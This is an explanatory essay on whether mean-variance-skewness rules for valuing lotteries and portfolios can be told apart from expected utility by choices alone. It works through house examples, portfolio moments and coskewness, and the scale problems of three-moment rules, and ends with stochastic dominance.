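# Mean-variance-skewness preferences and expected utility: can choices between lotteries tell them apart?

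## Lotteries, moments and expected utility

Mean-variance-skewness preferences rank risky prospects by the average (mean), spread (variance) and lopsidedness (skewness) of their possible payoffs. Investors and finance researchers often value assets by statistics of this kind. Under expected utility theory, a person instead values an asset by assigning a number, called a utility, to each possible payoff and averaging the utilities, weighted by probability. Johnstone and Lindley (2013), in *Mean-Variance and Expected Utility*, describe a split between disciplines. Economists and statisticians mostly treat expected utility as the model of rational decision, while financial economists commonly work with the mean and variance, an approach Harry Markowitz introduced in the 1950s.

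Both methods apply to lotteries. A lottery is a list of money outcomes x₁, …, xₙ with known probabilities p₁, …, pₙ that add up to 1. Stefánsson, in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*, stresses that "lottery" is a technical term. It covers any risky option whose probabilities the person knows or acts as if they knew, so a share or an uninsured house can be a lottery. A sure amount of money is also a lottery, with one outcome of probability 1.

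### The moments of a lottery

The moments of a distribution are numbers that summarize it. Four definitions are enough here, where Σ means a sum over all outcomes.

- The mean is μ = Σ pᵢxᵢ, the probability-weighted average payoff.
- The variance is σ² = Σ pᵢ(xᵢ − μ)², the average squared distance from the mean. Its square root σ is the standard deviation, which is an amount of money again.
- The third central moment is m₃ = Σ pᵢ(xᵢ − μ)³, the average cubed deviation from the mean. Cubing preserves the sign of a deviation and magnifies the large ones, so m₃ is negative when the far-off outcomes lie mostly below the mean and positive when they lie mostly above it.
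- The standardised skewness is S = m₃ / σ³, a pure number.

Writers use "skewness" for both the third central moment m₃ and S, which scale differently. Doubling every payoff doubles the mean and the standard deviation, multiplies the variance by four and m₃ by eight, and does not change S. Adding £10 to every payoff raises the mean by £10 and changes none of the other measures.

Symmonds, Wright and colleagues (2011), in *Deconstructing risk*, give an example with two houses. In five years house A will be worth £115,000 with probability 0.70, £100,000 with probability 0.15, or £30,000 with probability 0.15. House B will be worth £170,000 with probability 0.15, £100,000 with probability 0.15, or £85,000 with probability 0.70. In thousands of pounds, the moments are these:

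| | House A | House B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 100 | 100 |
| Variance | 892.5 | 892.5 |
| Standard deviation | 29.87 | 29.87 |
| Third central moment | −49,087.5 | +49,087.5 |
| Standardised skewness | −1.84 | +1.84 |

For house A, the likely outcome of 115 adds 0.70 × 15³ = 2,362.5 to the third central moment, and the unlikely outcome of 30 adds 0.15 × (−70)³ = −51,450. The bad outcome has less than a quarter of the probability of the good one but dominates the sum because it lies much further from the mean. House B is the mirror image of house A around 100, so only the signs differ.

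A buyer who cares only about mean and variance must be indifferent between the two houses, so a buyer who prefers one is responding to something else. In terms of moments, that buyer has a preference about skewness, which is either a taste for a small chance of a windfall (house B) or a taste for a good result most of the time with a small chance of a bad one (house A). A moment rule ranks lotteries only by some of their moments, and a three-moment rule is one that uses the mean, the variance or standard deviation, and some form of skewness.

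### Expected utility and the certainty equivalent

Expected utility theory starts from a utility function u, which gives a number u(x) for each amount of money x. The value of a lottery is

EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ),

and the person prefers whichever lottery has the higher value. Neither the variance nor the skewness appears in the formula. Attitudes to risk come entirely from the shape of u.

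A person is risk averse if they would always rather have the mean of a lottery for certain than the lottery itself. Levin (2006), in *Choice under Uncertainty*, shows that an expected-utility maximiser is risk averse exactly when u is concave, meaning that each extra pound adds no more utility than the one before. Levin also defines a lottery's certainty equivalent as the certain amount c that the person finds as good as the lottery, so that u(c) = EU. For a risk-averse person, c is never above the mean.

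For a buyer with the utility function u(x) = ln x, a standard concave choice, the expected utility of house A is 0.70 ln 115 + 0.15 ln 100 + 0.15 ln 30 ≈ 4.522, which is the utility of a certain £92,060 or so. The same calculation for house B gives 4.571 and about £96,640. The buyer therefore prefers house B by about £4,600, although the formula contains no term for skewness. The preference comes from the curvature of the logarithm, which means that a fall from 100 to 30 lowers utility by 1.20, while a rise from 100 to 170 raises it by only 0.53. A buyer with a three-moment rule and a liking for positive skewness would make the same choice for what looks like a different reason.

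### The independence axiom

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that expected utility follows from a few conditions on a person's preferences. The person can rank any two lotteries (completeness), and the rankings do not run in circles (transitivity). Continuity means that if one lottery is better than a second and the second better than a third, some mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good as the one in between. The remaining condition, the independence axiom, is the most disputed. For any lotteries L, M and N, and any probability α above zero,

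L is at least as good as M if and only if αL + (1 − α)N is at least as good as αM + (1 − α)N.

Here αL + (1 − α)N is a mixture, a lottery that leads to L with probability α and to N otherwise. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Decision Making under Risk* explains the condition with a toss of a possibly unfair coin. If tails leads to N whatever the person picks, the choice between L and M matters only after heads, so the person should choose as they would without the coin.

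The axiom makes the value of a lottery linear in its probabilities, and the proof is short. Fix the best and the worst outcomes on offer, here £170,000 and £30,000. By continuity, for every lottery L there is a probability U(L) such that the person is indifferent between L and a gamble that pays £170,000 with probability U(L) and £30,000 otherwise. A higher chance of the better outcome is always preferable, which itself follows from independence, so the numbers U(L) rank lotteries correctly. Now mix L and M in the proportions α and 1 − α. Independence lets us put L's equivalent gamble in place of L, and then M's in place of M, without making the mixture better or worse. Only the two extreme outcomes remain, and if the person cares only about overall probabilities, all that matters is the total chance of £170,000. Therefore

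U(αL + (1 − α)M) = αU(L) + (1 − α)U(M).

Every lottery is a mixture of sure amounts, so applying the equation repeatedly gives U(L) = Σ pᵢu(xᵢ), where u(x) is the value of getting x for certain. This is the expected utility formula.

For example, the logarithmic buyer finds a certain £115,000 as good as a 77.5% chance of £170,000 (with £30,000 otherwise). The matching chances are 69.4% for £100,000 and 60.0% for £85,000. House A is then worth 0.70 × 0.775 + 0.15 × 0.694 + 0.15 × 0, or about a 65% chance of £170,000, and house B is worth about a 67% chance. The scale differs from the logarithms used above, but the ranking is the same, because multiplying a utility function by a positive number or adding a constant to it changes no choice.

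Moments do not generally average in this way. For example, a guaranteed £0 and a guaranteed £100 both have zero variance, but a fair coin toss between them has a variance of 2,500. Whether a moment rule can satisfy the independence axiom depends on how it combines the moments.

Many people violate the independence axiom. Maurice Allais produced the classic examples in 1953, and Stefánsson gives a version with modest stakes. Many people prefer £2,400 for certain to a 33-in-34 chance of £2,500, but many of the same people prefer a 33% chance of £2,500 to a 34% chance of £2,400. The second pair is the first with a 66% chance of nothing mixed into both options, so by independence the preference should not flip. In *Advances in Prospect Theory*, Tversky and Kahneman (1992) gave a similar pair of problems to 156 money managers, with payoffs that depended on the next day's movement in the Dow Jones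 index, and 53% of them made choices that together violate independence.

### Probability weighting

Probability weighting is the best-known way to account for such choices, and later experiments include it as a third candidate. The person still multiplies the value of each outcome by a weight and adds up the results, but the weights are transformed probabilities. Transforming each probability separately can lead a person to pick a lottery that is plainly worse, so Tversky and Kahneman adopted a method that John Quiggin had proposed in 1982, now called rank-dependent, which transforms cumulative probabilities. For gains, the method ranks the outcomes from best to worst and gives the best a weight of w(p₁), the next w(p₁ + p₂) − w(p₁), and so on. Tversky and Kahneman estimated the function w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ) from the choices of 25 graduate students, with a median γ of 0.61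 for gains. With that γ, the 15% chance of £170,000 in house B gets a weight of about 0.23, and the 15% chance of £30,000 in house A, as the worst outcome, gets about 0.35. If the buyer sees every payoff as a gain and values money at face value, house A is worth about £83,800 and house B about £105,700. Weighting therefore produces a strong preference for the positively skewed house without a skewness term or a curved utility function.

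Cumulative prospect theory, the full model in Tversky and Kahneman's article, combines these weights with a reference point. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from that point rather than as final wealth, and they weight the probabilities of gains and losses by separate functions. A loss counts for more than an equal gain (about 2.25 times as much at the median estimate). The broad pattern has held up well. In *Meta-Analysis of Prospect Theory Parameters*, Imai, Nunnari and colleagues pooled 812 estimates from 166 papers and found averages consistent with diminishing sensitivity to both outcomes and probabilities.

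### What an observer of choices would have to find out

Under expected utility, an outcome's contribution to a lottery's value depends only on the outcome and its probability. The £30,000 outcome adds 0.15 × u(30) to the value of house A, and would add the same to any other lottery in which it had a 15% chance. Under a moment rule, its contribution depends on its distance from the mean, which depends on all the other outcomes too. The two calculations differ, but they can still lead to the same choices.

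The two houses show how easily expected utility and mean-variance-skewness preferences can coincide. Suppose an observer learns that a buyer values house A at £92,060 for certain and house B at £96,640. These are the certainty equivalents of the logarithmic buyer, but the three-moment rule V = μ − 0.189σ + 1.245S gives the same values to within £10, with money in thousands of pounds and S taken as zero for a certain amount. The rule matches because its two adjustable weights can be chosen to fit any two valuations of these houses. Only further lotteries could test either account, and some will be much more useful for this than others.

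Symmonds and colleagues argued that choices alone cannot separate expected utility from a model based on summary statistics, because a polynomial in the moments can approximate any utility function. They therefore turned to brain imaging, though they also reported that a three-moment rule fitted their subjects' choices better than one common utility function did. Their argument is weaker than it sounds, because a good approximation may need many moments, and a rule limited to three, with fixed weights, is a much narrower hypothesis than "some function of the moments".

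The candidates can also be combined. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), Allais proposed that a person values a lottery by its expected utility plus a term that depends on its standard deviation and skewness.

Stefánsson notes that many economists have treated expected utility as a mathematical description of choices, not as an account of what goes on in a person's mind. On that reading, two rules are the same theory if they rank every lottery in the same order, so the only thing to discover is whether they rank any lotteries differently. An observer who also wants to know which calculation the person performs could learn this from choices only where the rankings differ.

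## The value functions used in portfolio choice

A portfolio is a set of assets with a share of the investor's money in each. Its payoff depends on how all the assets perform, so every portfolio is a lottery, and an investor chooses one from a very large number. Three-moment rules originated in this problem. Outcomes in finance are usually expressed as returns, meaning gains or losses as a fraction of the money invested, and the moments of returns are defined the same way as the moments of money outcomes.

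### Mean and variance

In *Portfolio Selection*, Markowitz (1952) rejected the rule that an investor should maximise expected return, because it never makes a diversified portfolio better than every undiversified one. A portfolio's expected return is the weighted average of its assets' expected returns, so an investor who cares only about expected return can do no better than put everything into the asset with the highest one. Markowitz thought diversification was common and sensible, so he concluded that the rule fails both as a description of investors and as advice to them.

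Variance gives a reason to diversify because it does not average in this way. With a share w in asset 1 and the rest in asset 2, the variance of the portfolio is

σ² = w²σ₁² + 2w(1 − w)σ₁₂ + (1 − w)²σ₂²,

where σ₁₂ is the covariance, the average product of the two assets' deviations from their means. If both assets have a standard deviation of 20% and their covariance is zero, an equal split has a standard deviation of only 14.1%. What matters is the covariances and not just the number of assets. Markowitz's example was a portfolio of sixty railway securities, which is less diversified than one of the same size spread over railways, utilities, mining and manufacturing, because firms in the same industry tend to do badly together. Markowitz also denied that enough assets would remove risk altogether, since returns are too closely correlated. The investor therefore faces a trade-off, and should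 choose among the efficient portfolios, those with the lowest variance for their mean and the highest mean for their variance. Bruno de Finetti had published a mean-variance model in Italian in 1940, as Johnstone and Lindley point out, but it was little known until recently.

James Tobin used the mean and standard deviation in 1958 to explain why people hold cash when bonds pay interest. Suppose a bond pays interest at a rate r, and its price may rise or fall, with an average change of zero and a standard deviation s. An investor with a share A in bonds and the rest in cash has an expected return of Ar and a standard deviation of As. Holding more bonds raises both in fixed proportion, so a risk-averse investor may well keep some cash. Tobin chose the standard deviation because a high value means a chance of large gains and an equal chance of large losses. That description fits symmetric returns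 but not skewed ones, such as those from a lottery ticket or an uninsured house.

### The case for adding skewness

Markowitz had already linked the third central moment to a "propensity to gamble". An investor who likes a high mean, dislikes variance and cares about nothing else will never accept a fair bet, one with an average gain of zero. If the third central moment also matters to the investor, some fair bets become acceptable. Markowitz left it out because he thought many investing institutions want to avoid gambling.

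*Risk and the Required Return on Equity* (Arditti, 1967) argues for including skewness without assuming that people like gambling. *The n-Moment Insurance CAPM* (Kozik and Larson) retells its central example, a bet with equal chances of losing $10,000 and winning $20,000. Arditti expected a rich person to pay more for this bet than a poor person, whom the loss would ruin. This is true under logarithmic utility, where the bet is as good as a certain gain of about $4,890 for someone with $1,000,000 and as bad as a certain loss of about $1,770 for someone with $15,000.

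Arditti then showed that anyone whose risk aversion falls with wealth must prefer positive skewness. The usual measure of risk aversion at wealth x is −u″(x)/u′(x), the proportional rate at which the utility of an extra pound declines. It falls with wealth only if u‴ > (u″)²/u′, and the right-hand side is never negative, so the third derivative of u must be positive. In a Taylor-series approximation to expected utility, the third derivative multiplies the third central moment. Arditti's case for skewness therefore rests on expected utility theory and the plausible assumption that people become less risk-averse as they get richer.

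Some people may not share this preference. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) observe in *On stochastic control problems with higher-order moments* that if the mean and variance stay fixed, higher skewness usually goes with a lower median or a lower most likely outcome. In the earlier example, house B is the one with positive skewness, but its most likely value is £85,000, compared with £115,000 for house A.

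### Coskewness

An investor who likes skewness wants it in the portfolio as a whole. How much a single asset contributes depends mostly on how it moves with everything else. Let d stand for a deviation from the mean and E for a probability-weighted average. Adding a small amount ε of asset i to a portfolio P changes the third central moment of the portfolio by

3ε E[dᵢ d_P²] + 3ε² E[dᵢ² d_P] + ε³ E[dᵢ³].

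The average in the first term, E[dᵢ d_P²], is the asset's coskewness with the portfolio. The asset's own third central moment appears only in the last term, where it is multiplied by ε³, which is one millionth for a holding of 1%. A small holding therefore affects the portfolio's third central moment almost entirely through coskewness, which is positive if the asset tends to do well when the rest of the portfolio moves a long way in either direction.

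For example, suppose a portfolio gains £10 with probability 0.25, loses £10 with probability 0.25 and otherwise stays the same. A second asset gains £2 when the portfolio changes in value and loses £2 when it does not. Both have zero skewness, and their covariance is zero. Together they pay −£8, −£2 or +£12 with probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. The mean is zero, but the third central moment is 0.25 × (−512) + 0.5 × (−8) + 0.25 × 1,728 = 300, and S is about 0.76. All of this skewness comes from the coskewness, 0.5 × 2 × 100 = 100, which enters the third central moment three times. If the second asset instead lost £2 when the portfolio changed in value and gained £2 when it did not, the third central moment would be −300.

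Kraus and Litzenberger (1976), in *Skewness Preference and the Valuation of Risk Assets*, worked out what such preferences mean for prices. They extended the capital asset pricing model (CAPM), the standard account of asset prices in a market of mean-variance investors. In the original model, an asset's expected return above the risk-free rate is proportional to its beta, which is its covariance with the whole market divided by the market's variance. The extended version, in Kozik and Larson's notation, is

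E(rᵢ) − r_f = b₁βᵢ + b₂γᵢ,

where gamma (γ) is the asset's coskewness with the market divided by the market's third central moment. The beta or gamma of a portfolio is the weighted average of those of its assets, and the market as a whole has a beta and a gamma of 1. From monthly data, Kraus and Litzenberger estimated b₁ at 1.119% and b₂ at −0.212% a month. The negative sign is the expected one if the market is positively skewed, since investors then accept a lower return on assets that add to its skewness.

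Later tests disagree about how much coskewness matters. Kozik and Larson report that Irwin Friend and Randolph Westerfield found inconclusive evidence in 1980. In 1989, Kian-Guan Lim found strong support in data from 1933 to 1982. In 2000, Campbell Harvey and Akhtar Siddique sorted stocks by past coskewness and found that those with the most negative coskewness returned 3.60% a year more than those with the highest. *A multivariate test of the covariance-co-skewness restriction for the three moment CAPM* finds that coskewness is statistically significant but much less important than covariance, and that the Kraus–Litzenberger model does not describe expected returns adequately.

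Even a large and stable price for coskewness would not show that investors follow a three-moment rule, because Arditti's expected-utility maximisers would also pay for it. Probability weighting is easier to distinguish from expected utility in market data. Barberis and Huang (2007) showed in *Stocks as Lotteries* that if investors follow cumulative prospect theory, a security's own skewness can affect its price, unlike in a standard expected utility model. A three-moment rule applied to the whole portfolio gives almost no weight to the own skewness of a small holding, for the reason above, so here it makes nearly the same prediction as expected utility. Market prices also result from many people's choices, so we cannot infer from them the rule that any one person follows.

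### Diversification reduces wanted skewness too

Suppose an investor splits a sum equally over n independent assets with identical distributions, each with standard deviation σ and third central moment m₃. Each asset gets a share of 1/n. Variances of independent assets add up, and so do their third central moments, because every covariance and coskewness between different assets is zero. For the portfolio, then,

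- the variance is n × σ²/n² = σ²/n, so the standard deviation is σ/√n;
- the third central moment is n × m₃/n³ = m₃/n²;
- the standardised skewness is (m₃/n²) / (σ/√n)³ = S/√n.

Diversifying therefore shrinks the unwanted standard deviation and the wanted standardised skewness by the same factor. Take a speculative share in which £100 becomes £600 with probability 0.2 and is otherwise lost. An investor with £100 who spreads it over n such shares has a mean payoff of £120 in every case, with these other moments:

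| Number of shares | Standard deviation (£) | Third central moment (£³) | Its cube root (£) | Standardised skewness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 240 | 20,736,000 | 274.7 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 120 | 1,296,000 | 109.0 | 0.75 |
| 25 | 48 | 33,178 | 32.1 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 24 | 2,074 | 12.8 | 0.15 |

An investor with a strong enough preference for skewness will hold a single stock rather than diversify, which a mean-variance investor would see as a mistake.

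Real assets are not independent, and diversification does not remove the common part of their returns or its skewness. Jondeau and Rockinger (2006), in *Optimal Portfolio Allocation under Higher Moments*, cite several studies in which crashes are more frequent than booms. An investor who spreads money over a whole market can therefore lose the positive skewness of individual shares and keep the negative skewness of the market.

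### Computing a three-moment portfolio

A mean-variance investor's problem is convex, which means that the quantity to minimise is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. Any method that keeps moving downhill will reach it. Adding the third central moment removes this guarantee. Suppose an investor with the rule V = μ − aσ² + bm₃ puts a share w in one of two independent assets with identical distributions, and 1 − w in the other. Writing σ² and m₃ for the moments of a single asset, the value of the portfolio works out as

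V = μ − aσ² + bm₃ + w(1 − w)(2aσ² − 3bm₃).

If 2aσ² is larger than 3bm₃, an equal split is best. If it is smaller, an equal split is the worst choice, and the value function has two peaks, one at each extreme where everything is in a single asset. When the assets differ slightly, one peak is higher, but a local search can stop at the lower one.

With more assets, the set of attainable results also becomes irregular. Wang, Liu and colleagues describe a 1995 finding by Hiroshi Konno and Ken-ichi Suzuki that the efficient frontier, now a surface in three dimensions, is not concave. It has kinks where the best portfolio jumps between a corner solution and a mixed one. They also cite Gustavo de Athayde and Renato Flôres, who found in 2004 that minimising variance for a given mean and skewness does not always give the same frontier as maximising skewness for a given mean and variance.

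The amount of data is another obstacle. The third central moment of a portfolio of n assets is a sum over all triples of assets, which requires n³ coskewness numbers. Many are duplicates, and Jondeau and Rockinger give the number of distinct ones as n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6. That is 10 for three assets and almost 27 billion for a market of 5,440 stocks, compared with about 15 million variances and covariances for the same market.

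Early researchers relied on approximate methods. In polynomial goal programming, which Tsong-Yue Lai applied to skewness in 1991, the investor weights a portfolio's shortfalls from separate goals for its moments. Jondeau and Rockinger object that these weights have no clear relation to any utility function, so it is unclear how close the chosen portfolio comes to maximising expected utility. Other researchers used genetic algorithms, which *Solving High-Order Portfolios via Successive Convex Approximation Algorithms* (Zhou and Palomar, 2020) describes as slow random searches.

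Zhou and Palomar used four moments, adding the average fourth power of deviations (kurtosis), which investors are supposed to dislike because it measures extreme results in both directions. They note that such problems are in general NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in reasonable time. Their method starts from a portfolio and replaces the difficult function with a convex one that has the same slope at that point. It solves this easier problem, moves part of the way towards the solution and repeats. The method converges to a stationary point, where no small change brings a first-order improvement, though a better portfolio may exist elsewhere. Noravesh (2022), in *Sparse Non-Convex Optimization For Higher Moment Portfolio Management*, applied the same approach to the three-moment problem and gave non-convexity as one reason practitioners make little use of higher moments.

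*Yau's Affine-Normal Descent for Large-Scale Unrestricted Higher-Moment Portfolio Optimization* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) makes the problem manageable for whole markets by avoiding the coskewness numbers. Its method calculates a candidate portfolio's return in each past period, then averages the squares, cubes and fourth powers of the deviations from the mean. The memory required then grows with the number of stocks times the number of periods. The paper also gives conditions under which the four-moment problem is convex. If z is the deviation of the portfolio's return in one period, that period adds c₂z² − c₃z³ + c₄z⁴ to the quantity to minimise, where the c's are the investor's weights. This curve bends upwards everywhere if 3c₃² ≤ 8c₂c₄. The weights that match a common utility function with a relative risk aversion of 6 are c₂ = 3, c₃ = 7 and c₄ = 14, which satisfy this condition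 comfortably (147 against 336). A three-moment rule has c₄ = 0, so it fails the condition for any positive weight on skewness. The failure comes from large gains, and the problem is still convex if no portfolio can beat its own mean by more than c₂/(3c₃) in any period.

Wang, Niu and colleagues tested their method on 5,440 Chinese stocks, using prices at five-minute intervals from January 2020 to June 2025. They chose portfolios using the data up to the end of 2023 and held them fixed for the rest of the period. With a moderate target for expected return, the higher-moment portfolio earned 41.68% a year in the test period, against 36.24% for the mean-variance portfolio, and its largest fall from a peak was 1.7 percentage points smaller. With an ambitious target, the gain in return shrank to 2 percentage points because both methods had to choose nearly the same few stocks. These results are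 weak evidence for skewness itself, because the main comparison emphasized kurtosis, the results varied with the period, and at the moderate target both portfolios were about as concentrated as an equal split over two stocks.

Other work concerns investors who revise their portfolios over time. *A Stationarity-Based Regret Framework for Time-Varying Nonconvex Composite Optimization* (2026) includes a method, tested on S&P 500 prices, that updates a four-moment portfolio at each time step. Wang, Liu and colleagues address the problem that a plan that is best by today's moments may no longer be best when the investor recalculates them tomorrow. They look for plans that the investor would have no reason to abandon later. In the linear models they solve, the weight on skewness does not affect the plan, so an observer could not infer that weight from the investor's choices.

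### Three ways to write the rule

Markowitz noted that replacing the variance with the standard deviation leaves the set of efficient portfolios unchanged, because the two rise together. The choice between them matters more when a rule adds the moments together with fixed weights. Three forms of such a rule are common, each with a positive weight a on dispersion and a positive weight b on skewness. The last column shows what happens when every payoff is multiplied by a positive number t.

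| Form | Value V | Units of a | Units of b | Value after scaling by t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance form | μ − aσ² + bm₃ | 1/£ | 1/£² | tμ − t²aσ² + t³bm₃ |
| Linear standardised form | μ − aσ + bS | none | £ | tμ − taσ + bS |
| Cube-root form | μ − aσ + b∛m₃ | none | none | tV |

The variance form is the three-moment version of the function optimised both by Zhou and Palomar and by Wang, Niu and colleagues. The cube-root form uses the measure of market skewness in Kraus and Litzenberger's model, the cube root of the third central moment, which is in units of money. The linear standardised form is attractive because S is the textbook measure of skewness and does not depend on the currency.

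If two lotteries have the same mean and variance, as the two houses do, all three forms assign a higher value to the one with the higher skewness. The forms also have similar implications for equal splits over independent, identical assets. If the skewness term of a single asset outweighs its dispersion term, the investor should hold only one, and otherwise as many as possible. The forms differ in how the size of the stakes affects a choice, which an experimenter can test by multiplying the payoffs.

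In the variance form, only the mean matters for small enough stakes, and the third central moment dominates for very large ones. In the cube-root form, every term grows in proportion to the stakes, so a person who prefers one lottery to another when the payoffs are in pounds must also prefer it when they are in pence or in millions of pounds. In the linear standardised form, the skewness term stays the same size while the other terms shrink with the stakes, so only skewness matters for small enough stakes.

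### The scale problem of the linear standardised form

This last property has strange consequences. As an illustration, take a = 0.5 and b = £0.10, and suppose someone offers a free 99% chance of £1, with nothing otherwise. The mean is £0.99 and the standard deviation is √(0.99 × 0.01) ≈ £0.0995. The third central moment is 0.99 × 0.01³ + 0.01 × (−0.99)³ ≈ −0.0097, which makes S about −9.85. The value of the offer is

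V = 0.99 − 0.5 × 0.0995 + 0.1 × (−9.85) ≈ −£0.04.

Receiving nothing for certain has a value of zero if we take S as zero (strictly, S is undefined because the standard deviation is zero). A person who follows the rule would therefore turn down a gift that cannot lose money.

The problem is worse for smaller prizes. A 99% chance of £t has a value of about 0.94t − 0.985, which is positive only if t is above about 1.05. For a prize of one penny the value is −£0.98, so the person would pay up to 98p to avoid a free 99% chance of a penny. Positive skewness makes the person overvalue a lottery instead. A 1% chance of a penny has an S of +9.85, and the person would pay about 98p for it, although it can never pay more than 1p.

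Changing the weights changes only how small t must be for the problem to appear. If a lottery has negative S and μ is larger than aσ, its value is negative whenever t is below b|S|/(μ − aσ), and there is always such a t if b is positive. Weights that suit large stakes can therefore give absurd values for small ones. The rule that matched the logarithmic buyer's valuations of the two houses, for example, adds £1,245 for each unit of S, so it values the free 99% chance of £1 at about −£12,260.

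The same fault affects investors who can keep part of their money in cash. Mixing an asset with cash shrinks its deviations but does not change S. If an investor with £100 puts even one penny into the speculative share described above, the portfolio's S is 1.5, the same as if the whole £100 were in the share. With a = 0.5, each extra pound in the share adds £0.20 to the mean but £1.20 to the penalty for standard deviation. The investor therefore wants the smallest possible holding above zero, and if money is perfectly divisible, no best portfolio exists.

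The other forms avoid the problem at small stakes. With the same numbers for a and b, in each form's own units, the free 99% chance has these values:

| Prize | Variance form | Linear standardised form | Cube-root form |
|---|---|---|---|
| £0.01 | £0.01 | −£0.98 | £0.01 |
| £1 | £0.98 | −£0.04 | £0.92 |
| £100 | −£920.70 | £93.04 | £91.89 |

The variance form instead fails when stakes are large. With these weights, a person would refuse a free 99% chance of any prize above about £29.50, because the cubed term outgrows the mean. They would also prefer a 1% chance of £35 to £35 for certain. Smaller weights raise these thresholds, and an analyst who knows the largest stakes in advance can choose weights that put the thresholds above them. However, the rule is then usable only for lotteries up to a certain size.

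The cube-root form works equally well at every scale, but it implies that a person has the same attitude to risk in pence as in millions. It is also extremely sensitive to slight asymmetry. With a standard deviation of £100, an S of 0.001 gives a cube root of £10, and an S a thousand times larger raises this only to £100. The form can also imply refusing free money. With a = 0.5 and b = 0.1, a free 10% chance of £1 has a value of 0.10 − 0.15 + 0.04, or just below zero. The standard deviation term causes this, since μ − 0.5σ, with no skewness term, is already negative for every free chance below 20%. Karl Borch, a Norwegian insurance theorist, used related examples against mean-variance analysis in 1969.

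Another option multiplies S by the standard deviation, giving V = μ − aσ + bσS. The weights then have no units, V grows in proportion to the stakes, and small asymmetries have only small effects. However, this function overvalues long shots. For a free chance p of a prize, σS equals the prize times 1 − 2p, which approaches the full prize as p approaches zero. With the same weights, a one-in-a-million chance of £1 million would be worth about £99,500.

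## Stochastic dominance and the preference for skewness

A person who turns down a free chance of a prize makes a mistake, whatever their attitude to risk. Stochastic dominance makes such judgements precise. One lottery dominates another if every expected-utility maximiser in a broad class finds it at least as good. An observer can then rank the two without knowing anyone's utility function.

### The three orders of dominance

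Stochastic dominance compares lotteries X and Y by how far each may fall short of an amount of money x. The shortfall is x minus the payoff, or zero if the payoff is at least x. X dominates Y if X passes the relevant test for every x.

| Order | Test for every amount x | Who then finds X at least as good as Y |
|---|---|---|
| First | X has no higher probability of paying x or less | Everyone who prefers more money (u′ ≥ 0) |
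| Second | X has no higher expected shortfall | Those who are also risk averse (u″ ≤ 0) |
| Third | X has no higher expected squared shortfall | Those who are also prudent (u‴ ≥ 0) |

All three tests use the cumulative distribution function F(x), the probability of a payoff of x or less. The first-order test compares the values of F at each x. The second-order test compares the area under F up to x, which equals the expected shortfall below x. The third-order test compares the integral of that area up to x, which equals half the expected squared shortfall. Xu (2026), in *Portfolio Optimization Based on Markowitz Stochastic Dominance Criteria*, traces the first order to Quirk and Saposnik in 1962, the second to several papers from 1969 and 1970, and the third to Whitmore in 1970.

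*The reference interval in higher-order stochastic dominance* (Wang and Wu, 2024) proves that each test holds exactly when everyone in the corresponding class agrees. For the third order, one direction is easy to see. The negative of the squared shortfall below x is a utility function in the third class, so if everyone in the class agrees, the test must hold. The other direction holds because sums of such functions with positive weights approximate every utility function in the class.

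First-order dominance implies second-order dominance, which implies third-order dominance. Each successive order requires fewer people to agree and so ranks more pairs of lotteries. Third-order dominance ranks the two houses from the first section, but second-order dominance does not. At x = £115,000, house A has the lower expected shortfall (£15,000 against £23,250), but at x = £85,000 house B does (zero against £8,250). Risk-averse people can therefore disagree about them. The expected squared shortfall is never higher for house B. At x = £100,000, for example, it is 157.5 for house B and 735 for house A, in thousands of pounds squared. House B therefore dominates in the third order, and every risk-averse and prudent expected-utility maximiser will choose it, including the logarithmic buyer.

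Economists also use higher orders of dominance, but they don't all define them the same way. Some use tests over all amounts of money, while others use tests within a fixed interval and add conditions at its upper end. Wang and Wu show that the two definitions agree up to the third order but can differ from the fourth order on. In their example, two lotteries pay between 0 and 1, and one dominates the other in the fourth order if the analyst's interval runs to 2 but not if it stops at 1.

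### What dominance implies about moments

If X dominates Y in any of the three orders, then:

- the mean of X is at least as high as the mean of Y;
- if the means are equal, the variance of X is no higher;
- if the means and variances are both equal, the third central moment of X is no lower.

Guan, Zou and Hu (2026), in *Moment inequalities for higher-order (inverse) stochastic dominance*, credit the general result to Fishburn in 1980 and O'Brien in 1984. The proof takes x above every possible payoff, so the shortfall is x − X and its expected square is x² − 2xE[X] + E[X²]. For very large x, any difference in means outweighs a difference in E[X²], so X can pass the third-order test against another lottery only if its mean is at least as high. If the means are equal, E[X²], and therefore the variance, must be no higher for X. Integrating the third-order test once more gives a comparison of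 expected cubed shortfalls. If the first two moments are equal, X's third moment must be at least as high, because it enters the expected cubed shortfall with a negative sign.

Guan and colleagues also show that if X strictly dominates Y in the third order, the two lotteries cannot have the same mean, variance and third central moment. So if every three-moment rule is indifferent between two lotteries, neither strictly dominates the other in the third order.

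The condition on variance applies only when the means are equal. When they differ, the dominant lottery can have the higher variance. For example, a 10% chance of £20 first-order dominates a 10% chance of £10, but its variance is 36 rather than 9.

The converses also fail. An even chance of £100 has a higher mean than a certain £40, but a sufficiently risk-averse person will take the £40. The other two converses fail even for the logarithmic buyer, who is both risk averse and prudent. The payoffs here are the buyer's total wealth:

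| Lottery | Mean | Variance | Third central moment | Certainty equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £1 (10%) or £11 (90%) | 10 | 9 | −72 | £8.65 |
| £6 or £14 (50% each) | 10 | 16 | 0 | £9.17 |
| £1 (12%), £6 (82%) or £16 (6%) | 6 | 9 | 45 | £5.13 |
| £3 or £9 (50% each) | 6 | 9 | 0 | £5.20 |

In the first pair, the buyer prefers the lottery with the higher variance. In the second pair, the means and variances are equal, and the buyer prefers the lottery with the *lower* third central moment. Under logarithmic utility, the 12% chance of ending up with £1 outweighs the 6% chance of £16. A three-moment rule with any positive weight on skewness ranks the second pair the opposite way.

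*Increasing Risk* (Rothschild and Stiglitz, 1970) gives the best-known argument that variance is a poor measure of risk. It compares four definitions of what it means for Y to be riskier than X. Three are equivalent: every risk averter prefers X to Y; Y has the same distribution as X plus noise that averages zero at every value of X; and a series of shifts of probability from the centre to the tails, each leaving the mean unchanged, turns X into Y. The fourth, that Y has a higher variance, is not equivalent, because it ranks every pair of lotteries with equal means, including many on which risk averters disagree.

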